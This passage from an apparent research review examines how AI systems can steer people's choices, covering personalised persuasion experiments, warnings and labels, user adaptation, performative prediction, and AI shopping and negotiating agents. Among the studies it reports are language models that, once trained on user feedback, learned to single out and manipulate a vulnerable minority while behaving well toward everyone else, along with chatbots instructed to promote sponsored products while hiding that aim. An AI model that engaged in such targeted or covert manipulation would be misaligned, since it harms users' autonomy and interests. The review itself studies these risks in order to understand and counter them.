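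The learning rate after an unrewarded choice was the least consistent across tasks. The link between people's rates in the boxes task and the memory task was slightly negative, though not statistically significant. This matters for George and colleagues' method, which relies on how people respond to unrewarded choices. If that response changes from task to task, a person who is resistant in one app may not be resistant in another.

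Measurement error can't easily explain these weak links. When Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who learned the same way in every task, their analysis showed the expected links each time. For most comparisons, the links between tasks were significantly weaker in real people.

Researchers can also use a model to look for connections between tasks without measuring a learning rate. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected choices from 601 people, each assigned six of 12 tasks. They trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another, then tested it on new people. The table shows roughly the probability the model typically gave to a person's actual response when it received different information alongside a description of the new task.

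| Type of new task | Nothing else | Another person's choices in an earlier task | The same person's choices in an earlier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Risk and delay | 41% | 42% | 45% |
| Categories and estimates | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Social decisions | 32% | 33% | 34% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because in both the model received an example of how somebody behaves. Using an example from the right person added at most about 3 points. The gain was largest for risk and delay, so people's attitudes to risk may carry over better than the way they learn from rewards. However, Asano and colleagues measured only prediction and did not try to steer anyone.

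Some groups may also be more susceptible on average. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that misleading AI explanations worked best on people who were younger, had less formal education or trusted AI highly. Such differences could help a steerer choose whom to approach, but they don't show that different people need different messages, which personalisation depends on.

### Personalised compared with what?

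Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal facts added only 0.43 points to persuasion, while other studies have reported much larger gains. The results differ partly because researchers compare personalised messages with different things.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person in short online debates. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person who did not have them.

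That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it can't show what the personal facts contributed. The odds were 49% higher when GPT-4 had the facts than when it didn't, with a 95% interval from −3% to +128%. The researchers originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. With only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large benefit.

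How much personal data adds also depends on how strong the message is without it. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Personal facts may be more useful when a model has room for only one argument than when it can present many, as the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes another case in which adding a comparison group mattered. In three experiments on political persuasion, Lin and colleagues gave everyone personalised answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a group that received answers without personalisation and found no significant difference between the personalised and non-personalised answers.

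Comparing correct with incorrect personalisation can also be misleading. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested both against generic messages in two experiments with 658 and 642 people. Each participant read six short appeals from cancer charities, three written by people and three by GPT-4.5, and could donate any part of a 10-cent bonus. The correctly personalised appeals suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, while the incorrectly personalised ones suited someone with the opposite profile.

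In the first experiment, personalised appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, they raised 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's appeals were the same in both experiments, but the human appeals in the second came from new writers, who wrote the personalised versions for people like themselves. This may explain part of the difference between the experiments.

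In both experiments, participants rated GPT-4.5's correctly personalised appeals as no more persuasive than its generic ones, and its wrongly personalised appeals as less persuasive. Without the generic appeals for comparison, researchers would have mistaken the harm from wrong personalisation for a clear benefit from correct personalisation.

A steerer therefore needs accurate data as well as plenty of it. If a correct match adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 3, personalisation helps on average only when the data are right for more than 75% of people. Caffier and colleagues tested an extreme error by reversing the reader's whole profile. Getting only someone's age wrong might do much less damage.

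### What kind of data, and how the model uses it

A model can use personal data to choose a better argument or just to change how it presents the same one. Yazan and colleagues tested the second use with 407 people, who had to decide whether to approve a budget for a flood barrier in an imaginary city. Experts recommended the budget, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against it. Every version of the assistant used the same counterarguments, but some explained them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and some used a warm tone with praise and emojis.

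The plain, unpersonalised assistant shifted people's confidence the most. Personalisation and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive. With both, it was more persuasive than with either alone, but not more than the plain version. People's decisions did not differ detectably between the versions. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

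The assistant told people that it was basing its explanations on their background, which may have seemed artificial or put them on their guard. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about a system that uses people's personal data to choose its arguments without telling them.

Psychological traits may be more useful for persuasion than a list of hobbies. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a 2024 paper by Matz and colleagues, reports seven sub-studies in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's personality, political orientation or moral values. The personalised messages influenced attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. But intentions are weaker evidence than choices, since people's stated preferences changed more than what they did with their money in the Google DeepMind experiments.

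Matching a chatbot's own personality to the user seems to help less. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a topic with a version of GPT-5 that was either extroverted or introverted and argued for or against a position. People found the model more trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy. However, people can find a model persuasive because they already agree with it, so these ratings don't show that it changed their minds.

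Data about a person's state during a conversation might reveal more than a fixed profile. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about this, they rated these conversations 1.42 points more persuasive than the others on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had the measurements. They moved towards it in 53% of those conversations, compared with 26% of the others.

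These are large differences, but the measurements may not have caused them. When the model received the measurements, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%. A more assertive style might have been enough to persuade people, and a model can adopt one without heart-rate data. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the instructions and giving the model another person's measurements, much as Asano and colleagues gave their model another person's choices.

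Together, the experiments are compatible with a small average benefit from personalisation, which varies with the data and how a model uses them. Most of the large gains come from small samples or from comparisons that changed something besides personalisation.

### A small average can hide a vulnerable minority

A model can learn to treat vulnerable people differently even when nobody asks it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate that 2% while behaving appropriately with the others.

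The training rewarded only good feedback, and manipulation was an effective way to get it from the vulnerable users. Further safety training, and using another model to filter out harmful replies during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the experiments show what such training can teach a model but don't measure how many real people are vulnerable or how easily a model could recognise them.

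An average can hide this kind of harm. If a system moves 2% of its users by 40 points and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.8 points. On a service with a million users, that 2% is 20,000 people whose choices have changed a great deal. Even the gain of 0.43 points from personal facts could in principle come from 2% of people moving by more than 21 points each. Nothing in Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggests that it did, but the average alone can't rule it out.

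More personal data could therefore put a minority at greater risk while barely changing the average. Testing a model on a random sample of users is a poor way to detect this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 contains only two of them on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Testers need to recruit enough people from groups that may be vulnerable, compare how the model behaves towards them and towards others, and report the effect on each group separately.

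## Accounting for people who adapt to being steered

Nobody told the players of the two-button game that a program was trying to influence their choices. Outside the laboratory, some people will suspect it, read a warning, or learn from experience. A short warning can halve a chatbot's effect on people's political opinions, but a warning and labels made little difference when people chose a real product. People can also exploit simple learning algorithms if they see how the algorithms respond and have time to experiment.

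### Warnings about the steerer's aim

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people from being persuaded. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a model that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had been fairly persuasive on them before. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The third group saw the label and the model's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

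Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 when people also saw the instructions. People learned almost nothing from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Those who saw the instructions reported arguing back more. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a label, so they didn't cut the conversation short.

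A warning can make people harder to persuade even if it doesn't say which side the model will argue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. A model then tried to change participants' views on housing or another political issue. The warning reduced the change of opinion by 48% on average (95% interval 37 to 60%). Also telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference. Together, the two studies suggest that people become more resistant when they learn that a chatbot may have been prompted to persuade them, but not when they learn only that it is a machine.

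### What people choose after a warning

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested warnings on real choices. In their study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of these guesses that was correct, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

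| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

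The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a range from about a 1-point increase to a 12.5-point reduction. Even a 12.5-point reduction would be only 30% of the 41 points by which that share exceeded chance with the persuasive chatbot.

One possible reason is that the political chatbots mostly argued against views people already held, so a warning gave them grounds to defend those views. The readers had little reason to avoid a sponsored book, which was on average as good as any other. If that is right, warnings protect people least when the options seem about equally good, as in the two-button game. Wei and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which disclosure affected how people rated AI-generated content more than it affected what they selected or shared.

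Participants could also swap their book for $1, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants could decide again. In each group with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout, so the labels apparently hadn't helped them see how the chatbot was influencing their choice.

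Telling the chatbot to hide its intent halved its effect above chance, to about 21 points. If companies had to fear the consequences of being caught, that fear might therefore limit how much they steer even customers who never notice.

### How long protection lasts and what it costs

Neither study of political warnings tested whether people's increased resistance lasted for days or weeks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it.

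Training might protect people for longer than a notice does. In inoculation, people practise on weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise the real thing later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a meta-analysis which found that inoculation also made people more resistant to arguments the training had not covered. It also describes a campaign that showed 90-second training videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. But much of this work concerns misinformation in fixed messages. A chatbot can try another argument when the first one fails, so the protection may not carry over to chatbots.

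A warning could also make people distrust accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. This is reassuring, but they measured overall trust in AI, not belief in accurate claims. In the British experiment, people who had seen the chatbot's instructions rated it 5 points colder and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, even though the instructions were to use facts and evidence. An honest public health campaign might face the same reaction.

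Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning before conversations with an accurate model and a misleading one. Suppose that, without a warning, each model moves people by 12 points. If the warning reduced the misleading model's effect to 6 points and the accurate model's to 11, it would have helped people tell the two apart. If both effects fell to 6, the warning would have reduced the influence of good information as much as bad.

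### When people exploit the algorithm

People can learn to steer an algorithm themselves. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had 681 people run a firm that competed with a computer-controlled firm for 40 rounds. In each round, both firms decided how much to produce. As long as total production stayed below 109, profits followed a simple formula:

*profit = own quantity × (108 − own quantity − other firm's quantity)*

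Above that, the price was zero and each unit lost 1. People knew that the computer followed a fixed algorithm, but not which of five it was. Most played online, where the only reward was a place on a list of high scores.

One algorithm chose the most profitable reply to the person's last quantity, which is half the difference between 108 and that quantity, plus a little random noise. If someone always produced 54, the computer settled near 27. The person then earned 1,458 per round, the Stackelberg value, and the computer earned 729. One player did better by repeating a cycle of four quantities. The table leaves out the noise.

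| Person's quantity | Computer's quantity | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player flooded the market in one round, which drove the computer out of the market in the next, and then profited while the computer gradually returned. This cycle earned an average of 1,520 per round, just short of the 1,522 that the best possible cycle would have earned.

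Most people were less inventive. Against this algorithm, first-time players earned more than the computer but slightly less than the 1,296 that each firm earns in equilibrium. Experience seemed to help. A simple way to get the computer to produce less was to produce at least 50 in nearly every round, and 19% of first-time players did this, compared with 32% of those who played again. However, online players chose whether to return, so the repeat players may have been unusually keen.

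People did badly against an algorithm that copied whichever firm had just earned more. When people produced a lot, the algorithm did too, and both firms' profits collapsed.

None of these algorithms tried to steer anyone or planned beyond the current round, so an algorithm trained to steer people would probably be harder to exploit. Knowing that an algorithm is present may not help people. In Normann and Sternberg's (2022) laboratory markets with three firms, a firm that used an algorithm earned less than its rivals, but whether people were certain that an algorithm was present had no significant effect on how much firms colluded. Similarly, the AI label had no effect on persuasion.

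### Choices meant to teach an algorithm

People also change what they do to influence what an algorithm learns about them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second.

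The researchers also led half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These participants liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones.

A platform's records therefore partly reflect what users believe about its algorithm, and may mislead someone trying to steer users who treats the records as evidence of taste alone. But adapting to the algorithm isn't necessarily resisting it, since people who rate more songs to get better recommendations also give the platform more data about themselves.

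Some people will give up money to teach an AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Participants responded to 24 proposals offering them between $1 and $6 out of $10. In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their answers would train an AI they would meet later, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group rejected more offers of $3 or less.

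In a second experiment with 339 participants, people also rejected more of these offers when only others would meet the AI. But rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round.

People who had trained an AI kept behaving differently in a later session, even though they knew that their answers would no longer train it, according to *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five studies. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article, Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. If so, a steerer might be able to create a lasting habit just by telling people that an AI is learning from them.

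### When a model goes out of date

A model can become inaccurate because people respond to the way a company uses it. Suppose that in January, 70% of an online shop's customers buy a product as soon as they see it. A model trained on these data predicts each customer will buy at once. In February, the shop starts sending a discount code to everyone who leaves without buying. Customers learn to wait for the code, only 40% buy at once, and the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. After the shop retrains it on February's data, the model predicts that customers will wait, and it is right 60% of the time in March if the shop keeps sending codes.

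But the shop may stop sending codes when it sees that most customers are waiting for them. If customers then return to buying at once, the retrained model is right only 30% of the time. Retraining it again brings back January's prediction, the shop starts sending codes again, and the cycle repeats.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues with formalising this problem as performative prediction. They call a model performatively stable if it still fits the outcomes that result from acting on its predictions. In the example, suppose the shop sends codes to two thirds of the customers who leave, and half of all customers then buy at once. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of buying at once stays correct as long as the shop keeps this policy.

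That model is correct on average but no better than a coin toss at predicting what any one customer will do. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match, by strict statistical standards, the outcomes they help to shape even when the model has the highest possible error. Such a match therefore doesn't show that a steerer has gained much control.

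### How fast a steerer can catch up

How much adaptation protects people depends on how quickly the steerer updates its model. If behaviour changes at a steady rate, the loss of accuracy is easy to estimate:

*error from delay = change in behaviour per day × average age of the data*

Suppose the share of customers who buy at once falls by half a percentage point per day. If the shop trains its model on one month's data and uses it throughout the next month, the data are 30 days old on average, so the predicted share is about 15 points too high. Daily retraining reduces this error to half a point, but one day's data contain fewer customers, so the prediction has more random error. The table assumes that the true share is close to 50%.

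| Retraining | Error from delay | Typical chance error, 100 customers a day | Typical chance error, 10,000 customers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 points | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Weekly | 3.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Daily | 0.5 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |

Of these options, the small shop does best with weekly retraining, which leaves a combined error of about 4 points. The large shop can retrain daily and get its combined error below 1 point. More data can therefore help a steerer even when its model was already good, because the steerer can better keep up with people as they adapt.

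People can adapt quickly when they know what is happening. In the music experiment, brief instructions changed their behaviour within a five-minute session. In the market game, they gained an advantage almost immediately over a computer that reacted only to their last move, but took much longer against one that reacted to all their past choices. Monthly retraining would be too slow to keep up with such changes.

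However, the dynamic programs in the two-button game don't need retraining to keep up with people's ordinary learning, because they react to every press. Their models become outdated only if people start responding to rewards in a new way, for example by deciding to ignore them. No experiment seems to have measured how fast people adapt to a steerer and how fast the steerer recovers.

### When adaptation protects people

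Adaptation is a form of learning, so a steerer may be able to model it. The shop's model failed because it didn't include whether customers could expect a discount code. With that information and data from both months, it could learn that 70% of customers buy at once without codes and 40% with them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) similarly treats the use of a predictive model as an intervention that has its own effect on people.

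Resistance can be as predictable as compliance. Someone who always does the opposite of what a chatbot recommends is as easy to steer as someone who always obeys, once the steerer has noticed the pattern.

A surer defence is to make choices that don't depend on what the steerer does. Someone who tossed a coin before every press in the two-button game would press the target button half the time on average, whatever the schedule. Against RaCaS, they would lose hardly any rewards, but only because the two buttons are equally good. Pensions and doctors can differ a lot in quality, so someone who chose one by tossing a coin could end up much worse off.

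People also can't adapt to what they never see, unless someone with access to the logs tells them. Players of the two-button game don't learn about the rewards they missed on the other button, so more experience may only convince them that the target button is better. In the market game, people saw both firms' quantities and profits after every round. Those who could see only the previous round produced slightly less against the best-reply computer than those who could see a longer record, averaging 49.2 units compared with 52.0. The longer record may have made the computer easier to exploit, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

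Adaptation is therefore most likely to help people who know that someone has a motive to steer them, can see what they are missing, and deal with the same steerer often enough to learn how it behaves. They also need a reason to resist and a workable alternative. Even then, the protection lasts only until the steerer learns to predict their new behaviour.

Researchers could measure this in the two-button game. They would warn some players, show others the rewards they had missed, and invite everyone back for several sessions. Between sessions, they would retrain the steerer for a random half of each group. If the target share fell at first and then recovered only for players with a retrained steerer, adaptation would have delayed the steering but not stopped it.

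## Accounting for choices handed to AI agents

People can also have an AI agent make or screen their choices, so that the steerer no longer deals with them directly. This is called protective delegation. The programs in the two-button game exploit the way people learn from the rewards they happen to find. An agent that compares whole offers, ignores the timing of rewards and keeps a complete record does not have to learn this way. Protective delegation can fail if the agent has exploitable habits of its own or works for somebody else.

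### Choosing, screening and warning

An agent can stand between a person and a steerer in three ways:

- It can choose. The person states what they want, and the agent picks and buys.
- It can screen. The agent cuts a long list of options down to a few, and the person picks one.
- It can warn. The person sees everything and decides, while the agent points out, for example, that discounts keep arriving just after they look at a rival's shop.

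If an AI agent makes the choice for a person, the steerer has to influence the agent. If the agent only narrows the options to a shortlist, getting onto that list becomes more valuable. Someone who picks at random among eight equally good products takes the steerer's product 12.5% of the time. The chance rises to 33% if that product is on a shortlist of three, but if it isn't on the list, steering the person is useless. If the agent only warns the person, the warning works only if the person acts on it. Warnings halved the effect of political chatbots but barely changed which e-books people chose.

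Handing a choice to software doesn't protect against steering if the software learns as people do. Dezfouli and colleagues steered simulated Q-learners about as far as they steered people, though no reward schedule could steer an agent that alternated between the task's two buttons. A perfect memory can even make software easier to steer. Braverman and colleagues' buyer kept overpaying because it remembered the earlier free rounds.

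### Misleading your own agent

An agent that uses a no-swap-regret learning rule limits a counterpart's gain to about the Stackelberg value. But the agent acts on the preferences its owner reports, and Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) showed in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that owners can gain by reporting false ones.

In one of their examples, shown here with larger numbers, two firms make the same product and let no-regret agents decide how much to produce. Each unit really costs $60 to make, and the price is $120 minus the total quantity:

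*profit = own quantity × (120 − total quantity − 60)*

| Cost reported to the agents | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report $60 | 20 | 20 | $80 | $400 | $400 |
| Firm 1 reports $45, firm 2 reports $60 | 30 | 15 | $75 | $450 | $225 |
| Both report $48 | 24 | 24 | $72 | $288 | $288 |

When firm 1 reports a cost of $45, its agent produces more than the true cost justifies. Firm 2's agent learns to produce less, and firm 1 gains more from that than it loses by overproducing. It earns $450, the Stackelberg value, which it would also earn by openly committing to make 30 units. But firm 2 has the same reason to understate its cost. Once neither firm can gain by changing its report, both report $48, and each earns less than if both had been honest. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

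Someone who sends an agent to bargain may face a similar temptation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyers' agents got larger discounts when they had smaller budgets, and discounts at the most and least successful budget levels differed by nearly 9 percentage points. A buyer might therefore get a better price by understating their budget to the agent. Part of the gap is automatic, though, because an agent with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. If the buyer understates the budget too much, the agent may turn down a deal the buyer would have wanted.

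### Agents as shoppers

Shopping agents have had strong habits of their own. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked three language models to pick one of eight products. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels, then estimated how much each feature changed the odds that a model would choose it:

*new odds = old odds × e^(effect of the feature)*

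A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the log-odds by 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.89. The new odds are 0.321, or a 24.3% chance. The table shows the same calculation for other features and models.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
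| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A shop that controls its layout and badges could therefore steer these agents without offering them a better deal. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to prevent this. They did penalize sponsored products, by 11 to 21%. In the e-book experiment, a warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about 9%. The two experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but they don't suggest that agents are far better than people at discounting advertising.

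Sellers could influence the agents too. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description without inventing any features, its share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few raised the share by more than 15 points.

An agent's habits affect everyone who uses it. People differ in how they respond to attempts to steer them, but a product description that appeals to one popular model may sway millions of purchases at once. The advantage may not last, since updates can change a model's preferences. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

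In principle, agents can also consider far more options than a person would. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), using a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when given the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to find businesses themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

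One likely reason is that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. Every model accepted the first offer it received at least 60% of the time, and some always did. A business could therefore win customers by answering quickly instead of offering a better deal.

Some of these weaknesses are shrinking. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed slightly cheaper products only about 9% of the time. In the Microsoft market, manipulative business descriptions swayed GPT-4o and small open models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these models are now at least a year old, so the sizes of their biases are a poor guide to those of current agents. Companies that don't control a shop's layout can also steer agents. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,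 2026) found that outside providers could influence what a GPT-5 assistant recommended and what simulated users then accepted.

### Sellers adapt to agents

A test with fixed offers can overstate how much an agent protects people, because sellers can change their prices and contracts in response. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, studied this in a simulated car rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by language models. The contract included an add-on that renters paid for unless they cancelled it online before a deadline. Half the renters received an assistant, which either only gave advice or could also cancel the add-on once the renter approved its plan.

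Simulated renters without help cancelled in time on 36% of rentals. With an assistant that gave advice, they did so on 93%, and with one that could act for them, on 97%. Warning the renters therefore worked almost as well as acting for them, but human renters might respond differently. The simulated renters reliably followed a plan once they had approved it, and they read the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking has found that at most 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement.

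While sellers kept their prices and fees fixed, assistants that could act saved their users $13.70 per rental day. Once sellers adapted, mainly by raising the daily rate, the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that came from completing bookings that renters would otherwise have failed to make, and sellers could recover little of this part. Renters without an assistant paid about $0.40 more, a difference that could be due to chance.

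Sellers could also block the assistants by requiring a phone call to cancel the add-on. Only 13% of assisted renters then cancelled in time. A steerer may therefore not need to influence an agent if it can make the person do the important step.

Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, found that a more accurate agent can leave its owner worse off. In this simulation, two sellers set their prices and how complicated their fees looked, and an AI buyer then picked an offer. The buyer found the best offer 84.0% of the time with a calculator, but only 68.6% of the time with verified totals for each contract instead. The calculator also gave better results when every combination of prices and fee descriptions counted equally.

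Ning then worked out which prices would be most profitable for sellers, given the mistakes each version of the buyer made. In the worst case, consumers gained 32.9 units with the calculator and 53.1 with the verified totals. The buyer's remaining mistakes with the calculator apparently made high prices more profitable. This reversal is uncertain, because repeating the analysis on resampled contracts put the advantage of verified totals anywhere from −13.3 to 33.8 units. But it shows why an agent's accuracy on a fixed set of offers is a poor measure of how well it protects consumers.

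### When one side has the stronger agent

A steerer's agent may negotiate with a weaker one. Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and three weaker models. When the buyer had the weaker agent, the price was 1.1 to 2.1% higher. When the seller had it, the price was 6.9 to 14.1% lower. For a seller who pays $80 for an item and normally sells it for $100, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6. Weak agents also broke their instructions more often, and the worst one exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases.

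The gap persisted with newer models and real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in December 2025, without human approval during the bargaining. The experiment ran four versions of the market at once. In the version that counted, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

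People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people may not be able to make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain harder.

The participants, who didn't know which model had made their deals, hardly noticed the gap. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A customer with a weak agent could therefore lose money on many purchases without seeing any reason to change agents.

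But a more capable model isn't always the better negotiator for its owner. In one set of supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $2,059 per deal as a buyer, while the much older GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349, because GPT-5.2 gave the seller a larger share of the gains. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also reports no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining performance, although Zhu and colleagues had found one among models of the same family. What a model learned in training to treat as a good deal may matter as much as its general ability.

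Unequal agents could still become a new source of economic inequality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. According to the paper, neither is likely to be an easy solution. Credentials would also do little for someone who has to deal with a large company that uses only a strong agent.

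### Whose interests the agent serves

All these tests assume that the agent is trying to help its user. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish platform agents, which serve the company that controls them, from agent advocates, which act only for the user. An agent advocate is like a lawyer who represents one side, whereas today's large platforms stand between buyers and sellers and profit from both.

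Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate unless governments and developers intervene. Large platforms already have users and data on how people work and shop, and they need to earn back the billions they have invested in AI. Their agents would also be hard to leave, because a new agent would lack the old one's years of knowledge about the user. That knowledge would help an agent both serve the user well and steer them.

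Their paper is an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how far such agents would steer people, but the e-book experiment gives some idea. Salvi and colleagues used five leading models from different developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences in how well they promoted sponsored books when told to, so a shop could probably get a similar effect from any of them. Only 22% of people noticed any bias in the persuasive chatbot, and people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used ordinary search, so satisfaction and trust are poor evidence that an agent is acting in the user's interest.

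Kapoor and colleagues propose making user-serving agents possible through public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. An agent advocate could run on the user's own device or in a private cloud, which would give the platform less data to learn from. It would still need search services to find sellers, and sellers willing to deal with it. A company might obstruct even a loyal agent by accepting cancellations only by phone, as in the rental market.

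### How much people delegate

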